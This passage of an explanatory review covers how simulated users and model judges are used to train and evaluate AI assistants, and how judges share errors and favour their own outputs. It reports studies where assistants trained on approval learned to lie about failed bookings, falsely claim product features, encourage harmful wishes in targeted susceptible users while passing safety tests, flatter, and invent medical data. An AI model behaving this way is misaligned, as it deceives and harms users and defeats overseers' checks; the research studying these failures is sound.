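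In one example, the assistant has to argue against mandatory climate disclosure but keeps agreeing with a user who supports it. The coaching note suggests granting that transparency is valuable, then asking whether it requires a legal mandate.

The training program calculates how likely the assistant is to write each word of its original reply, once with the note and once without. Each word (or word fragment) gets a weight:

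weight = σ(β × [log P(word with the note) − log P(word without it)])

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is 5. If the note makes a word *r* times as likely, the weight is r⁵/(1 + r⁵). The weight is 0.5 for a word that the note doesn't affect, 0.97 for a word it makes twice as likely, and 0.03 for a word it makes half as likely.

An extra training term then makes the words in the reply more likely, especially those with higher weights. It mostly reinforces the parts of the reply that still look right in hindsight. It doesn't produce a better reply or directly penalise bad words, so the assistant still has to find improvements by trial and error. The developers multiply this term by 0.01 before adding it to the usual objective. Once trained, the assistant sees only the conversation, without notes.

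The coach's advice can only be as good as the simulated thoughts. If the simulator gives the wrong reasons for people's annoyance, the note will include that error in more detail than a single number could.

### What the nine test simulators showed

*UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) built eight environments, with tasks that include booking travel, answering τ-bench customers, persuading someone and playing guessing games. *MIMESIS* trained an 8-billion-parameter assistant on five of these environments and tested it on all eight, with nine simulators it hadn't trained with.

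| Training | Mean score with nine unseen simulators |
|---|---|
| None | 18.49 |
| GPT-5.5 as the user | 26.10 |
| MIMESIS as the user | 29.54 |
| MIMESIS with coaching | 31.09 |

Replacing GPT-5.5 with MIMESIS raised the score under all nine simulators, and coaching raised it again under all nine. This looks like strong evidence for a better training partner. The scores for individual tasks give a more mixed picture. Averaged over the nine simulators, they are:

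| Task | Share of test | GPT-5.5 | MIMESIS | With coaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking travel | 47% | 13.3 | 13.8 | 17.4 |
| Customer service (τ-bench) | 16% | 14.1 | 15.6 | 14.3 |
| Answering questions by web search | 12% | 46.2 | 49.4 | 51.5 |
| Finding a hidden number rule | 8% | 6.3 | 20.5 | 17.0 |
| Solving a mystery story | 5% | 26.8 | 26.8 | 31.3 |
| Persuading | 4% | 30.8 | 38.8 | 40.0 |
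| Guessing what the user has in mind | 4% | 56.9 | 57.5 | 61.8 |
| Clarifying a vague request | 4% | 164.9 | 192.9 | 185.0 |

(The last task can score above 100 because it gives a separate reward for each missing detail that the assistant uncovers.)

About a third of the gain from switching to MIMESIS comes from the hidden number rule task. In Qian and colleagues' version, the assistant submits four numbers and a program calculates the result, so no model plays the user. The web-search task doesn't involve questioning a user either. Together, these two tasks contribute about 1.5 points of the 3.4-point gain. The assistant may have learned something from its simulated users that also helps with number puzzles, or the result may be due to luck in a single training run. A gain on these tasks would show up whichever simulator was in use, so the nine results are less independent than they appear.

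The gain in clarifying vague requests is more relevant, because the assistant had never trained on that task and a simulated user who volunteers less should teach it to ask questions. In customer service, MIMESIS added only 1.5 points, and coaching removed most of that gain. Coaching helped mainly with travel bookings.

The training algorithm also affected the results. *InfoPO*, which gives more credit to turns that bring in new information, averaged only 26.6 with MIMESIS as the training user, barely above the result for ordinary training with GPT-5.5.

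A test simulator can also fail to play the user. In all 672 turns that the developers examined, Claude Opus 5 refused to play the person being persuaded. The environment treated each refusal as an unchanged opinion and gave every assistant a score of zero. Without the logs, these scores would have looked like evidence that none of the assistants could persuade anyone.

No people tested any of these assistants. *MIMESIS* acknowledges this and says that simulators from different companies may share the same biases. The study by Suh and colleagues gives a reason for caution, since their basic prompt also produced large gains with unfamiliar simulators but none with people.

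### When part of the reply goes missing

If chat models are too forthcoming as simulated users, a natural remedy is to train with users who say less. *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple version of this by randomly replacing sentences in the simulated user's replies with a marker for inaudible speech. The user didn't know that anything was missing, so its goals, knowledge and manner stayed the same. Prompting it to be vaguer might have changed them.

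They trained assistants with 2 and 4 billion parameters on shop tasks from τ-bench's successor and on restaurant, hotel and travel bookings. The table shows success rates after standard training, either with complete replies or with replies in which each sentence had a 40% chance of being lost.

| Assistant and task | Complete replies in training, complete in test | 40% missing in training, complete in test | Complete in training, 40% missing in test | 40% missing in both |
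|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, shop | 53.9% | 47.1% | 41.2% | 39.2% |
| 4B, bookings | 85.5% | 85.9% | 74.6% | 74.8% |
| 2B, shop | 40.2% | 44.4% | 33.3% | 38.9% |
| 2B, bookings | 74.9% | 71.2% | 63.7% | 62.1% |

Every assistant was less successful when the simulated user's replies had sentences missing, but training with such replies didn't reliably help. The largest gain was 5.6 points, for the smaller assistant in the shop, and three runs of the same set-up varied by more than that (6.1 points). Mixing complete and incomplete replies, or gradually removing more sentences, made no reliable difference either.

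Asking more questions was not enough on its own. When Bao and colleagues warned an assistant that replies might be incomplete, it asked five times as often when a sentence was missing, but its success rate changed by less than 2 points. Many lost sentences don't matter, and the assistants were poor at telling which ones did. In 150 booking conversations where a useful detail seemed to have been lost, one well-timed request to repeat it undid 41% of the damage, while asking every time something was missing undid only 12%.

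The researchers then changed the training method. Their assistant writes itself a hidden summary of what the task requires, what is still missing and what its latest tool calls returned. The program uses these summaries to find turns in different rollouts where the assistant faced the same situation. Suppose that in two rollouts the assistant still lacks the date of a hotel booking after a failed search. In one it asks for the date and succeeds, and in the other it repeats the search and fails. The new method compares these turns and gives the question more credit than the repeated search, whereas the standard method gives every turn in a rollout the same credit.

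With 40% of sentences at risk in both training and testing, this method raised success on the booking tasks from 72.0% to 76.8% for the smaller assistant (with standard training rerun under matching settings) and from 74.8% to 81.5% for the larger one. The gain on the shop tasks was less certain because the larger assistant beat the best alternative by only 1 point and the method used a different reward for those tasks.

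Most of the benefit seems to come from better assignment of credit rather than from the difficult users. The larger booking assistant, trained by the same method with complete replies only, still succeeded 80.8% of the time when replies were incomplete. Training with difficult users added just 0.7 points for this assistant and 3.9 for the smaller one.

This is a narrow test of difficult users, because no people took part and a real customer who forgets to mention a date doesn't leave a marker in its place. Still, it shows that making a simulated user harder to serve isn't enough to make it better at training an assistant. Leaving out a sentence may only make the assistant's success depend more on luck. The fine-tuned simulator in the study by Suh and colleagues differed from the prompted ones in what it wrote, and the assistant could learn from that.

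### Why UserRL's assistants did better with people

On τ-bench, GPT-5.2 succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators than with recruited people. In contrast, Qian and colleagues found that their assistants succeeded more often with people than with GPT-4o as the simulated user on two guessing games. They had trained the assistants with Qwen3-32B as the user because one training run needs about 4 million simulated replies, which would have cost too much with a commercial model.

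| Game | Assistant | Score with GPT-4o | Score with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess what the user has in mind | 4B | 61.0% | 78.0% |
| Guess what the user has in mind | 8B | 56.1% | 78.0% |
| Explain a mystery story | 4B | 18.4% | 29.5% |

The rules of the games explain much of the difference. GPT-4o could answer the assistant's questions only with "Yes", "No" or "Maybe". The human players were told not to reveal the answer but could otherwise write what they liked, and some gave hints. One told the assistant, "The event kind of happens in the past, but not that far".

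On τ-bench, the simulated customers are usually more forthcoming. In both cases, the assistant did better with the user who gave it more information. The masking experiment supports this explanation, because assistants trained with complete replies lost 7 to 13 points when the only change was how much of each reply reached them.

The participants were also very different. The human players in the guessing games were five doctoral students in computer science who volunteered and knew what the games were testing. They also judged the assistant's answers, which GPT-4o did in the simulated version, so more lenient marking may have raised the scores. The τ-bench participants followed a customer's script and could make the assistant fail by misreading it, while the guessing-game players had fewer ways to spoil the result because they only had to answer questions about a known object.

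The samples are also small. The guessing game had 41 rounds, of which the 4-billion-parameter assistant won 32 with people and 25 with GPT-4o. Qian and colleagues call the test preliminary and note that other participants might behave differently.

A fairer comparison would limit people to the same three answers, or let GPT-4o give hints. If the scores then matched, the conflict with τ-bench would disappear. But the result wouldn't show that training with a simulated user had helped people, because the students didn't play with an untrained assistant. It would also be weak evidence about customer service. The students could give good hints because they knew the answer, whereas a customer who wants a refund usually doesn't know which steps the assistant has to take.

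## What happens when a simulated person's approval is the reward

Dana, the invented customer with the kettle, wanted her refund on PayPal, which the shop doesn't allow. Suppose an assistant tells her the money is on its way to PayPal but changes nothing in the shop's records. The database check gives the assistant 0. If the reward is Dana's rating instead, the assistant could earn 10 out of 10, because the simulated user sees the assistant's messages but not its tool calls.

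When a simulated person's approval is the reward, training reinforces whatever raises that approval, including false claims and flattery. An assistant can change the person's opinion by describing the result differently, but it can't change a database record that way. Database checks have gaps too, such as ignoring rudeness.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes what usually happens when an assistant is trained against a reward model, a model that predicts which replies people will prefer. The predicted score almost always goes up, but people's actual preference for the assistant rises at first and then often starts to fall, a pattern researchers call over-optimisation. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), flattery arises when a reward model gives higher scores to replies that mirror the user's views. The assistant then learns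 to agree with users whether or not they are right.

### Model-written preferences in place of paid raters

Early results with simulated approval were encouraging. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced paid raters with GPT-4 and other language models. These simulated raters compared two replies to the same request, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and the assistant was trained to raise the score that model predicted. A thousand comparisons cost $6 with simulated raters and $300 with people. Before the researchers added noise to the simulated raters' choices, those choices matched the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person's did (66%).

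Dubois and colleagues wanted to find out cheaply which training methods work, and then run the best ones with human feedback. They compared how eleven systems ranked under simulated feedback and evaluation with how the same systems ranked under human feedback and evaluation. The correlation was 0.98, or 0.94 without the systems that the researchers had evaluated but not trained.

A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people just as often, but its ratings were too consistent. With human raters, the assistant's win rate against a reference model rose as training pushed the reward higher, and then fell. The win rate did not fall when the single prompt supplied the ratings, so a developer relying on it would have trained too long. To reproduce the decline, the researchers used 13 simulated raters with different models and prompts, and reversed 25% of their choices at random. They suggest that inconsistent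 ratings make the reward model less accurate, which leaves more errors for training to exploit.

The added noise made the simulation more realistic but the trained assistant worse. These are win rates with human judges, all for the same training algorithm:

| Source of feedback in training | Win rate with people |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| 13 simulated raters with added noise | 43% |
| One consistent GPT-4 rater | 50% |
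| People | 55% |

The noisy raters were useful for choosing a method but not for training a product. Suh and colleagues found that a more realistic simulated user trains a better assistant. The two results are compatible because Suh and colleagues' simulator was more realistic in what it wrote, while separate judges supplied the reward.

Training with either human or simulated feedback also made answers longer. Picking the best of 16 answers by predicted score raised the average length from 278 characters to 570. Both kinds of rater preferred longer answers, so good agreement between them would not have shown that this was a problem.

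### When the rater is also the user

The raters in *AlpacaFarm* compared single replies to other people's requests. Users who rate their own conversations may have more reason to reward bad advice, because they may want to hear it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in four settings designed to test this:

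| Setting | What earned a high rating | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking, with a tool that always fails | Not hearing about the failure | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on trying something risky | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

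Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The training program treated the top sixteenth of conversations as if they had received a thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth a thumbs down. The assistant had already gone through safety training, but it learned the harmful behaviour within a few rounds.

Most people seeking therapy would not reward encouragement to take drugs, so the researchers also tried a population in which only 2% of users would. To see why so few can matter, suppose these susceptible users rate sound advice 4 and harmful advice 9, while everyone else rates sound advice 8 and harmful advice 2.

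| Assistant's behaviour | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 7.92 |
| Harmful advice for everyone | 2.14 |
| Harmful advice for the susceptible 2% only | 8.02 |

An assistant earns the most reward if it can tell susceptible users from others. Williams and colleagues' assistant learned to do so from notes about the user's character, and behaved properly with nearly everyone who wasn't susceptible. It didn't need to understand what makes a person vulnerable. When the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, it learned to give harmful advice to people who liked red. When the notes were identical, it had to rely on clues in the conversation and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with others.

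Such targeting is hard to detect because a random sample of 100 conversations would contain about two harmful ones. The assistant trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same after training as before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

One of the two kinds of safeguard the researchers tried was mixing in examples from safety training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve scores on the standard tests, so it could make a harmful assistant look safer.

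The other safeguard was a second model that removed harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but none of the four versions was clearly best. In the booking setting, the assistant stopped lying about the ticket and learned to discourage the user from travelling, for instance by mentioning the weather. The second model missed this subtler behaviour, even though it was given the failed booking and its instructions classed hiding such errors as deception. In the therapy and politics settings, it caught most of the harmful conversations, but the assistant learned from the borderline ones that remained.

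Williams and colleagues found that a few exploitable raters can be enough to corrupt an assistant, which is a reason to examine the individual conversations that earn the most reward. They tested no real users and chose settings where bad behaviour would be rewarded, so their experiments can't show how often user feedback corrupts an assistant in practice.

### Comfort, sales and long answers

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated user's final emotion score as the whole reward. A model played someone in distress and updated the score, which ranged from 0 to 100, after each reply. Training raised a small Qwen model's score on an emotional-support benchmark from 13.3 to 79.2, almost level with GPT-4o at 79.9.

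The score comes from the simulator's own reasoning and no outside fact confirms it, although Wang and colleagues call these rewards "verifiable". The same simulation system, running on the same model by default, supplied both the reward and the benchmark score. On everyday chat, which wasn't part of the training, the assistant scored 62.1, while GPT-4o scored 80.9. Wang and colleagues varied the simulated personas and goals to make the reward harder to exploit, but assistants trained without a private reasoning step still tended to settle on stock phrases such as "I'm here for you". The reported results don't show whether people would feel better after talking to any of these assistants.

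Simulated approval can be a poor training reward even when it predicts real approval. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people choosing between pairs of messages, and the models learned from the messages the audience preferred. Harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons, although the models were instructed to be truthful. For example, the share of one model's posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%.

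El and Zou then showed real people product descriptions written by the other model before and after training. People preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), so the gain in appeal carried over to them. They were choosing the description that made them more likely to buy, not judging its accuracy. Misrepresentation in these descriptions rose only from 2.28% to 2.60%. With one description for each of the 1,024 test products, that would be about three more descriptions, which could easily be chance. The evidence that rewarding approval led to dishonesty is stronger for the social media posts, but people didn't judge those.

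Training a simulated human can go wrong in the same way. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) used a small Qwen model to judge simulated replies. The trained models wrote implausibly long messages, repeated earlier lines, asked needless questions and listed alternative replies in brackets. Rewarding an appropriate length led them to exploit the judge in other ways. Claude Opus 4.5 was harder to exploit but too expensive to use as the judge during training.

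Flattery is fairly easy to measure with simulated users. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark for flattery in longer conversations, tested three assistants with several simulators. Changing the simulator moved each assistant's failure rate by no more than 7 percentage points, while failure rates across the assistants ranged from about 40% to 70%. A second score in the benchmark rose steeply with stronger simulators, so not every measure is this stable.

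### When both sides of the conversation learn

A simulated user that learns alongside the assistant creates a different problem, because the two can settle on language that works only between them. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook encountered this problem in *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), when they trained models to negotiate over books, hats and balls. Each side had its own values for the items, worth 10 points in total, and scored nothing if they failed to agree.

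The models first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. When reinforcement learning updated both negotiators, their messages drifted away from human language. The researchers therefore kept one negotiator fixed as an imitation of people and trained only the other. After every four reinforcement-learning updates, they also updated the learner on human dialogues. This kept its messages understandable, though the learner predicted human messages slightly worse than before.

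But a simulated partner that doesn't change keeps the same weaknesses. In this table, "planning" means the model simulates the rest of the conversation before choosing a message.

| Negotiator | Score with simulated partner | Score with people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% |
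| Both | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the negotiators' scores by 1.7 points with the simulated partner but didn't raise them with people. The trained negotiators tended to repeat the same demand, which worked on the simulated partner, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing. Lewis and colleagues also found negotiators pretending to want a worthless item so they could give it up later. The reward was a checked score rather than anyone's opinion, so checking outcomes doesn't prevent an assistant from learning to exploit an overly accommodating partner.

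### Asking for the rating after the consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a defence on people. They trained shopping assistants using a simulated customer who needed a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. When the customer rated the conversation straight away, the assistant learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Satisfaction rose during training while customers' actual benefit fell.

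In the alternative, the simulated customer decides whether to buy, learns whether the product meets the requirement, and then rates the assistant. The assistant's claims don't affect whether the product meets the requirement, so a false claim that leads to a bad purchase lowers the reward.

Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people through Prolific to shop with one of two assistants. Each person's benefit was −1 if they bought a product that lacked the required feature, 0 if they bought nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

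| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An ordinary satisfaction survey would have found no difference between the assistants. The participants chose from a short list of questions, read prepared answers and spent no money of their own. They didn't try an untrained assistant, so the study shows that training on later ratings works better than training on immediate ones, but not how much either helped. The method is easiest to apply when a model can reliably simulate the consequences, as with a missing feature. The consequences of advice about a career or a marriage are much harder to simulate.

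### Defences tested only on models

A developer can also correct the judge before training begins, but its worst errors may concern replies that the assistant rarely gives. In an idealised account of training,

new odds of a reply = old odds × e^(β × extra reward)

where β sets how hard training pushes and the extra reward is measured against the alternative reply. Suppose an assistant gives a flattering wrong answer 3% of the time and the judge scores it 0.75 higher than the right one. With a β of 4, the odds increase about twentyfold, and the wrong answer's share rises to 38%. A check of 100 typical answers would have turned up only about three wrong ones.

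Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, propose collecting the correct scores where they matter most. Their method, envelope sampling, draws on the replies the assistant would write after training against the uncorrected judge, and gives extra weight to the less likely ones. They tested it on trivia questions where the user had stated a wrong belief and the judge rewarded agreement. They calculated that training against the uncorrected judge would raise the assistant's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. Correcting the judge on 256 ordinary answers would leave the rate above 33%, while correcting it on 256 answers chosen by envelope sampling would bring the rate down to 2.1%. The researchers did not run the training itself, and the test allowed only two possible answers.

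In a second test, the researchers did train a model, to write notes from doctors' conversations with patients. The judge favoured notes that recorded vital signs such as blood pressure, which encouraged the model to invent them. After the researchers corrected the judge using eight ordinary notes, 19.8% of the trained model's notes contained three or more invented vital signs, compared with 1.0% when they used eight notes chosen by envelope sampling. GPT-5.6 supplied the reference scores in place of physicians, so the correction would have missed any mistake it shared with the judge.

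Another defence is to keep updating the reward model as the assistant changes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) did this for four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a larger reward model in place of human raters. Over-optimisation shrank but never disappeared, and most methods improved little after the third round. Keeping the ratings from every round worked much better than the alternatives. Suh and colleagues suggest updating simulated users similarly, by deploying the trained assistant and retraining the simulator on the new conversations.

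Developers can also combine several judges, either by averaging their scores or by using the lowest. If three judges give a reply 9, 8 and 3, the average is 6.7 and the lowest is 3. Using the lowest gives the assistant less reason to please only two of the judges. But combining judges works only if at least one of them spots the problem with a reply. In *AlpacaFarm*, both people and models preferred longer answers, so a panel of both would probably have rewarded length too.

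## Do the simulated human, the assistant and the judge make the same mistakes?

A second model is a useful check on the first only if it catches the first one's mistakes. In simulated conversations, the assistant, the simulated user and the judge are often closely related models, and sometimes one model plays all three. A shared error is a mistake that two models make, so neither flags it in the other.

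### How often two models are wrong together

Suppose an assistant and a judge each have to decide whether the shop's policy allows a particular refund. The assistant is wrong at a rate p1 and the judge at a rate p2. The correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0 if the assistant's mistakes give no hint of when the judge will err, and positive if the two tend to err on the same questions. The chance that both are wrong is

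joint error = p1·p2 + ρ × √(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2))

The first part of the formula is the overlap that chance would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from erring on the same questions. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family, such as two sizes of Llama, and 0.26 between models of different families. The table shows the formula's results for these values.

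| Assistant's error rate | Judge's error rate | Correlation | Both wrong | Assistant's errors that the judge misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0 | 4.0% | 20% |
| 20% | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% | 41% |
| 20% | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% | 49% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% | 32% |

Replacing the judge with an equally accurate one from another family lowers the joint error from 9.8% to 8.2%. Using a judge from the same family with half the error rate lowers it to 6.3%. A developer who swaps an accurate judge for a weaker one just to use another company's model could easily end up with more undetected mistakes.

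### How alike models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, most of them from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the other leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, two models that were both wrong picked the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

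Random guessing is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would probably choose them too. But a judge that makes the same mistake as the assistant can't flag it, whatever caused the mistake.

Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the researchers adjusted for company. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

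Kim and colleagues then had each judge model grade the others using its own answers as the key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it rejected their correct answers to questions it had got wrong. A developer who keeps the same judge while the assistant improves may therefore underestimate the improvement.

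Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. The basic form is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that are each right 90% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they match on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option.

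One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to be the main reason.

More capable models can therefore make fewer joint errors and still be worse at catching each other's. Suppose both error rates fall from 20% to 5% while the correlation rises from 0.36 to 0.60. The joint error drops from 9.8% to 3.1%, but the judge now misses 62% of the assistant's mistakes instead of 49%. (The rise to 0.60 is invented for illustration.)

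Goel and colleagues also had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models. Even after adjusting for accuracy, they found that every judge gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like its own. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the same questions, the Llama model had done better, with 51% right against 41%. The study found a correlation but did not show that similar mistakes caused the higher marks. Both this study and the one by Kim and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier.

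### What a different model family adds

Gorbett and colleagues tested the common advice to choose a checker from a different model family. They gave 15 models, with between 1.7 and 405 billion parameters, claims from five collections, covering subjects such as simple facts and film reviews, and counted how often two models both accepted a false claim. For most comparisons, they used two kinds of probes, which are simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity rather than its written answer.

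| Type of probe | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | Both accept a false claim, same family | Both accept a false claim, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

With both probes, mixing families made errors less correlated, but it reduced joint errors by less than a percentage point with one probe and not at all with the other. This is partly because two of the five families had only one model each, so those models could appear only in mixed pairs, and they were less accurate than average. When the researchers left them out, the joint error rate with the first probe was 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for mixed pairs. With the second probe, it was 8.4% for both.

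Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of the two models matters far more than whether they come from the same company. Mixing families usually has little downside and may help, but measuring joint errors on the developer's own tasks is a much better way to choose a checker.

Joint errors fell from 13.3% with written answers to 9.1% with the mass-mean probe, which reads internal activity. The probes were more accurate than the written answers, but their errors were at least as correlated.

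### Asking about a claim and its opposite

Gorbett and colleagues describe a partial check for shared errors that works without the right answers, which are normally needed to count them. They ask two models about a claim and, separately, about its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". Exactly one claim is true, so if both models accept both claims, they have certainly made the same mistake of accepting the false one.

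Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both also accept the true claim. The check establishes a joint error rate of at least 6%, but the real rate is 10%.

The other four cases may be what the researchers call shared flips, where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. If the judge and the simulated customer both believe that the shop allows PayPal refunds, both will also deny that it forbids them. Each model's answers are consistent, so the shared mistake looks just like agreement on the truth. The check also leaves out cases where one model accepts both claims and the other flips them, because only the first has contradicted itself.

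With written answers, the check found 71% to 98% of joint errors, depending on the collection. But the models tended to say yes to everything, which produces many contradictions. After the researchers adjusted for this, the check found 30% to 78%. It will find few errors in a model that has learned to answer opposite questions consistently, even if that model is often wrong.

Collecting more unlabelled answers can't reveal when both models mistake the false claim in a pair for the true one, because the same answers would be correct if the other claim were true. Finding these errors takes outside information. Developers can start with the claims both models accepted with little confidence, where joint errors were more common. Of the least confident tenth of jointly accepted claims, 23% were false, compared with 10% of jointly accepted claims overall.

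### Why nine judges can be worth about two

Adding judges has the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had labelled each question, and the majority label counted as correct.

Kohli borrowed a formula from survey sampling, where ten people from one household usually tell a pollster less than ten people from different households. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the effective number of independent votes is

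effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The figure is the number of unrelated votes whose average would be as steady as that of the correlated ones. The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more judges at that correlation would never raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Five judges already give 1.95.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. Kohli estimated that nine judges with the same individual weaknesses but unrelated errors would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 questions, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

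Many of the sentences are ambiguous, so some of these "errors" are readings that a sizeable minority of people shared. But ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result, because the effective number of votes was only 2.67 even on the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed. It was 1.99 in a test of choosing the better of two AI replies, which is closer to what a judge does in a simulation. In that test, the panel was right 92.7% of the time, and one of its members was right 95.5% of the time.

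Kohli found little benefit from mixing judges from different model families. Errors had a correlation of about 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them. The three most similar pairs of judges all came from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the most alike. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check labels for online shops, found a larger difference, with correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. By Kohli's formula, two judges from one family would count as 1.31 independent votes, and two from different families as 1.49. The whole panel of 21 counted as only about 2.6 votes, but it outperformed every individual judge.

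Panels can also help when their members lean in opposite directions. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), four judges compared two customer-service assistants and split evenly on 27% of conversations. On shop tasks, requiring at least three judges to accept a conversation put the measured difference between the assistants within 0.5 points of the true difference. Counting ties as acceptance exaggerated the difference by 8.3 points. A developer would need correct answers for some conversations to know which rule to use.

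The same arithmetic applies to training a simulated user. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) averages several judges' scores to make the reward steadier. Its theoretical guarantee assumes that the judges' errors are unrelated, which the paper acknowledges may not be true. If their errors were as correlated as those Kohli measured, averaging five judges would steady the reward about as much as averaging two with unrelated errors, and it would not reduce a mistake that all five make.

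### Judges that favour their own writing

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output above other text that people consider equally good. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested it with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which wrote summaries of news articles and then compared them in pairs. If one model gives its own summaries a 70% chance of being better than another's, and the other gives its own 60%, the two figures add up to more than 100%, so at least one of the judges must be biased. The totals exceeded 100% for every pair of models.

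GPT-4 could also tell its own summaries from those of people and the other two models 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing, the models' preference for it rose roughly in proportion to their ability to recognise it. In one of the two news collections, swapping the labels that showed who wrote each summary reversed the preferences of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which suggests that telling a judge that a text is its own can be enough to sway it.

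A model may also prefer its own answer because the answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separated the two cases and found that much of the self-preference of capable models was justified. Harmful self-preference was concentrated on tasks where the judge had itself done badly, and stronger models showed more of it when they erred. In these cases, the judge approves the assistant's mistake because it would have made the same one.

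Judges showed less harmful self-preference when they reasoned at length before deciding. In Kohli's panel, however, step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation between judges' errors from 0.39 to 0.46. Reasoning may therefore make each judge fairer to other models' work without making the judges' errors more independent.

Later studies also found self-preference in whole conversations. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models held medical conversations and judged them. They tended to rank their own conversations higher than outside judges did, with no consistent difference between two-turn and eight-turn conversations. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared judges with human labels and with six unrelated judges, and found a bias towards related models in most cases. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) used simulated customer complaints and found that all four judges gave their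 largest advantage to assistants from their own family, although the effect was much smaller for GPT-5.

Not every judge has this bias. When Dou and colleagues compared five models' ratings of conversations with the participants' own ratings, none of the models favoured its own assistant. A developer can test for the bias by comparing a judge's ratings with people's and checking whether they differ more for models related to the judge.

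### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour an assistant that was trained on a related model's answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 requests. They trained copies of two smaller models, called students, on each set of answers. The three models that wrote the answers then judged the students against one another.

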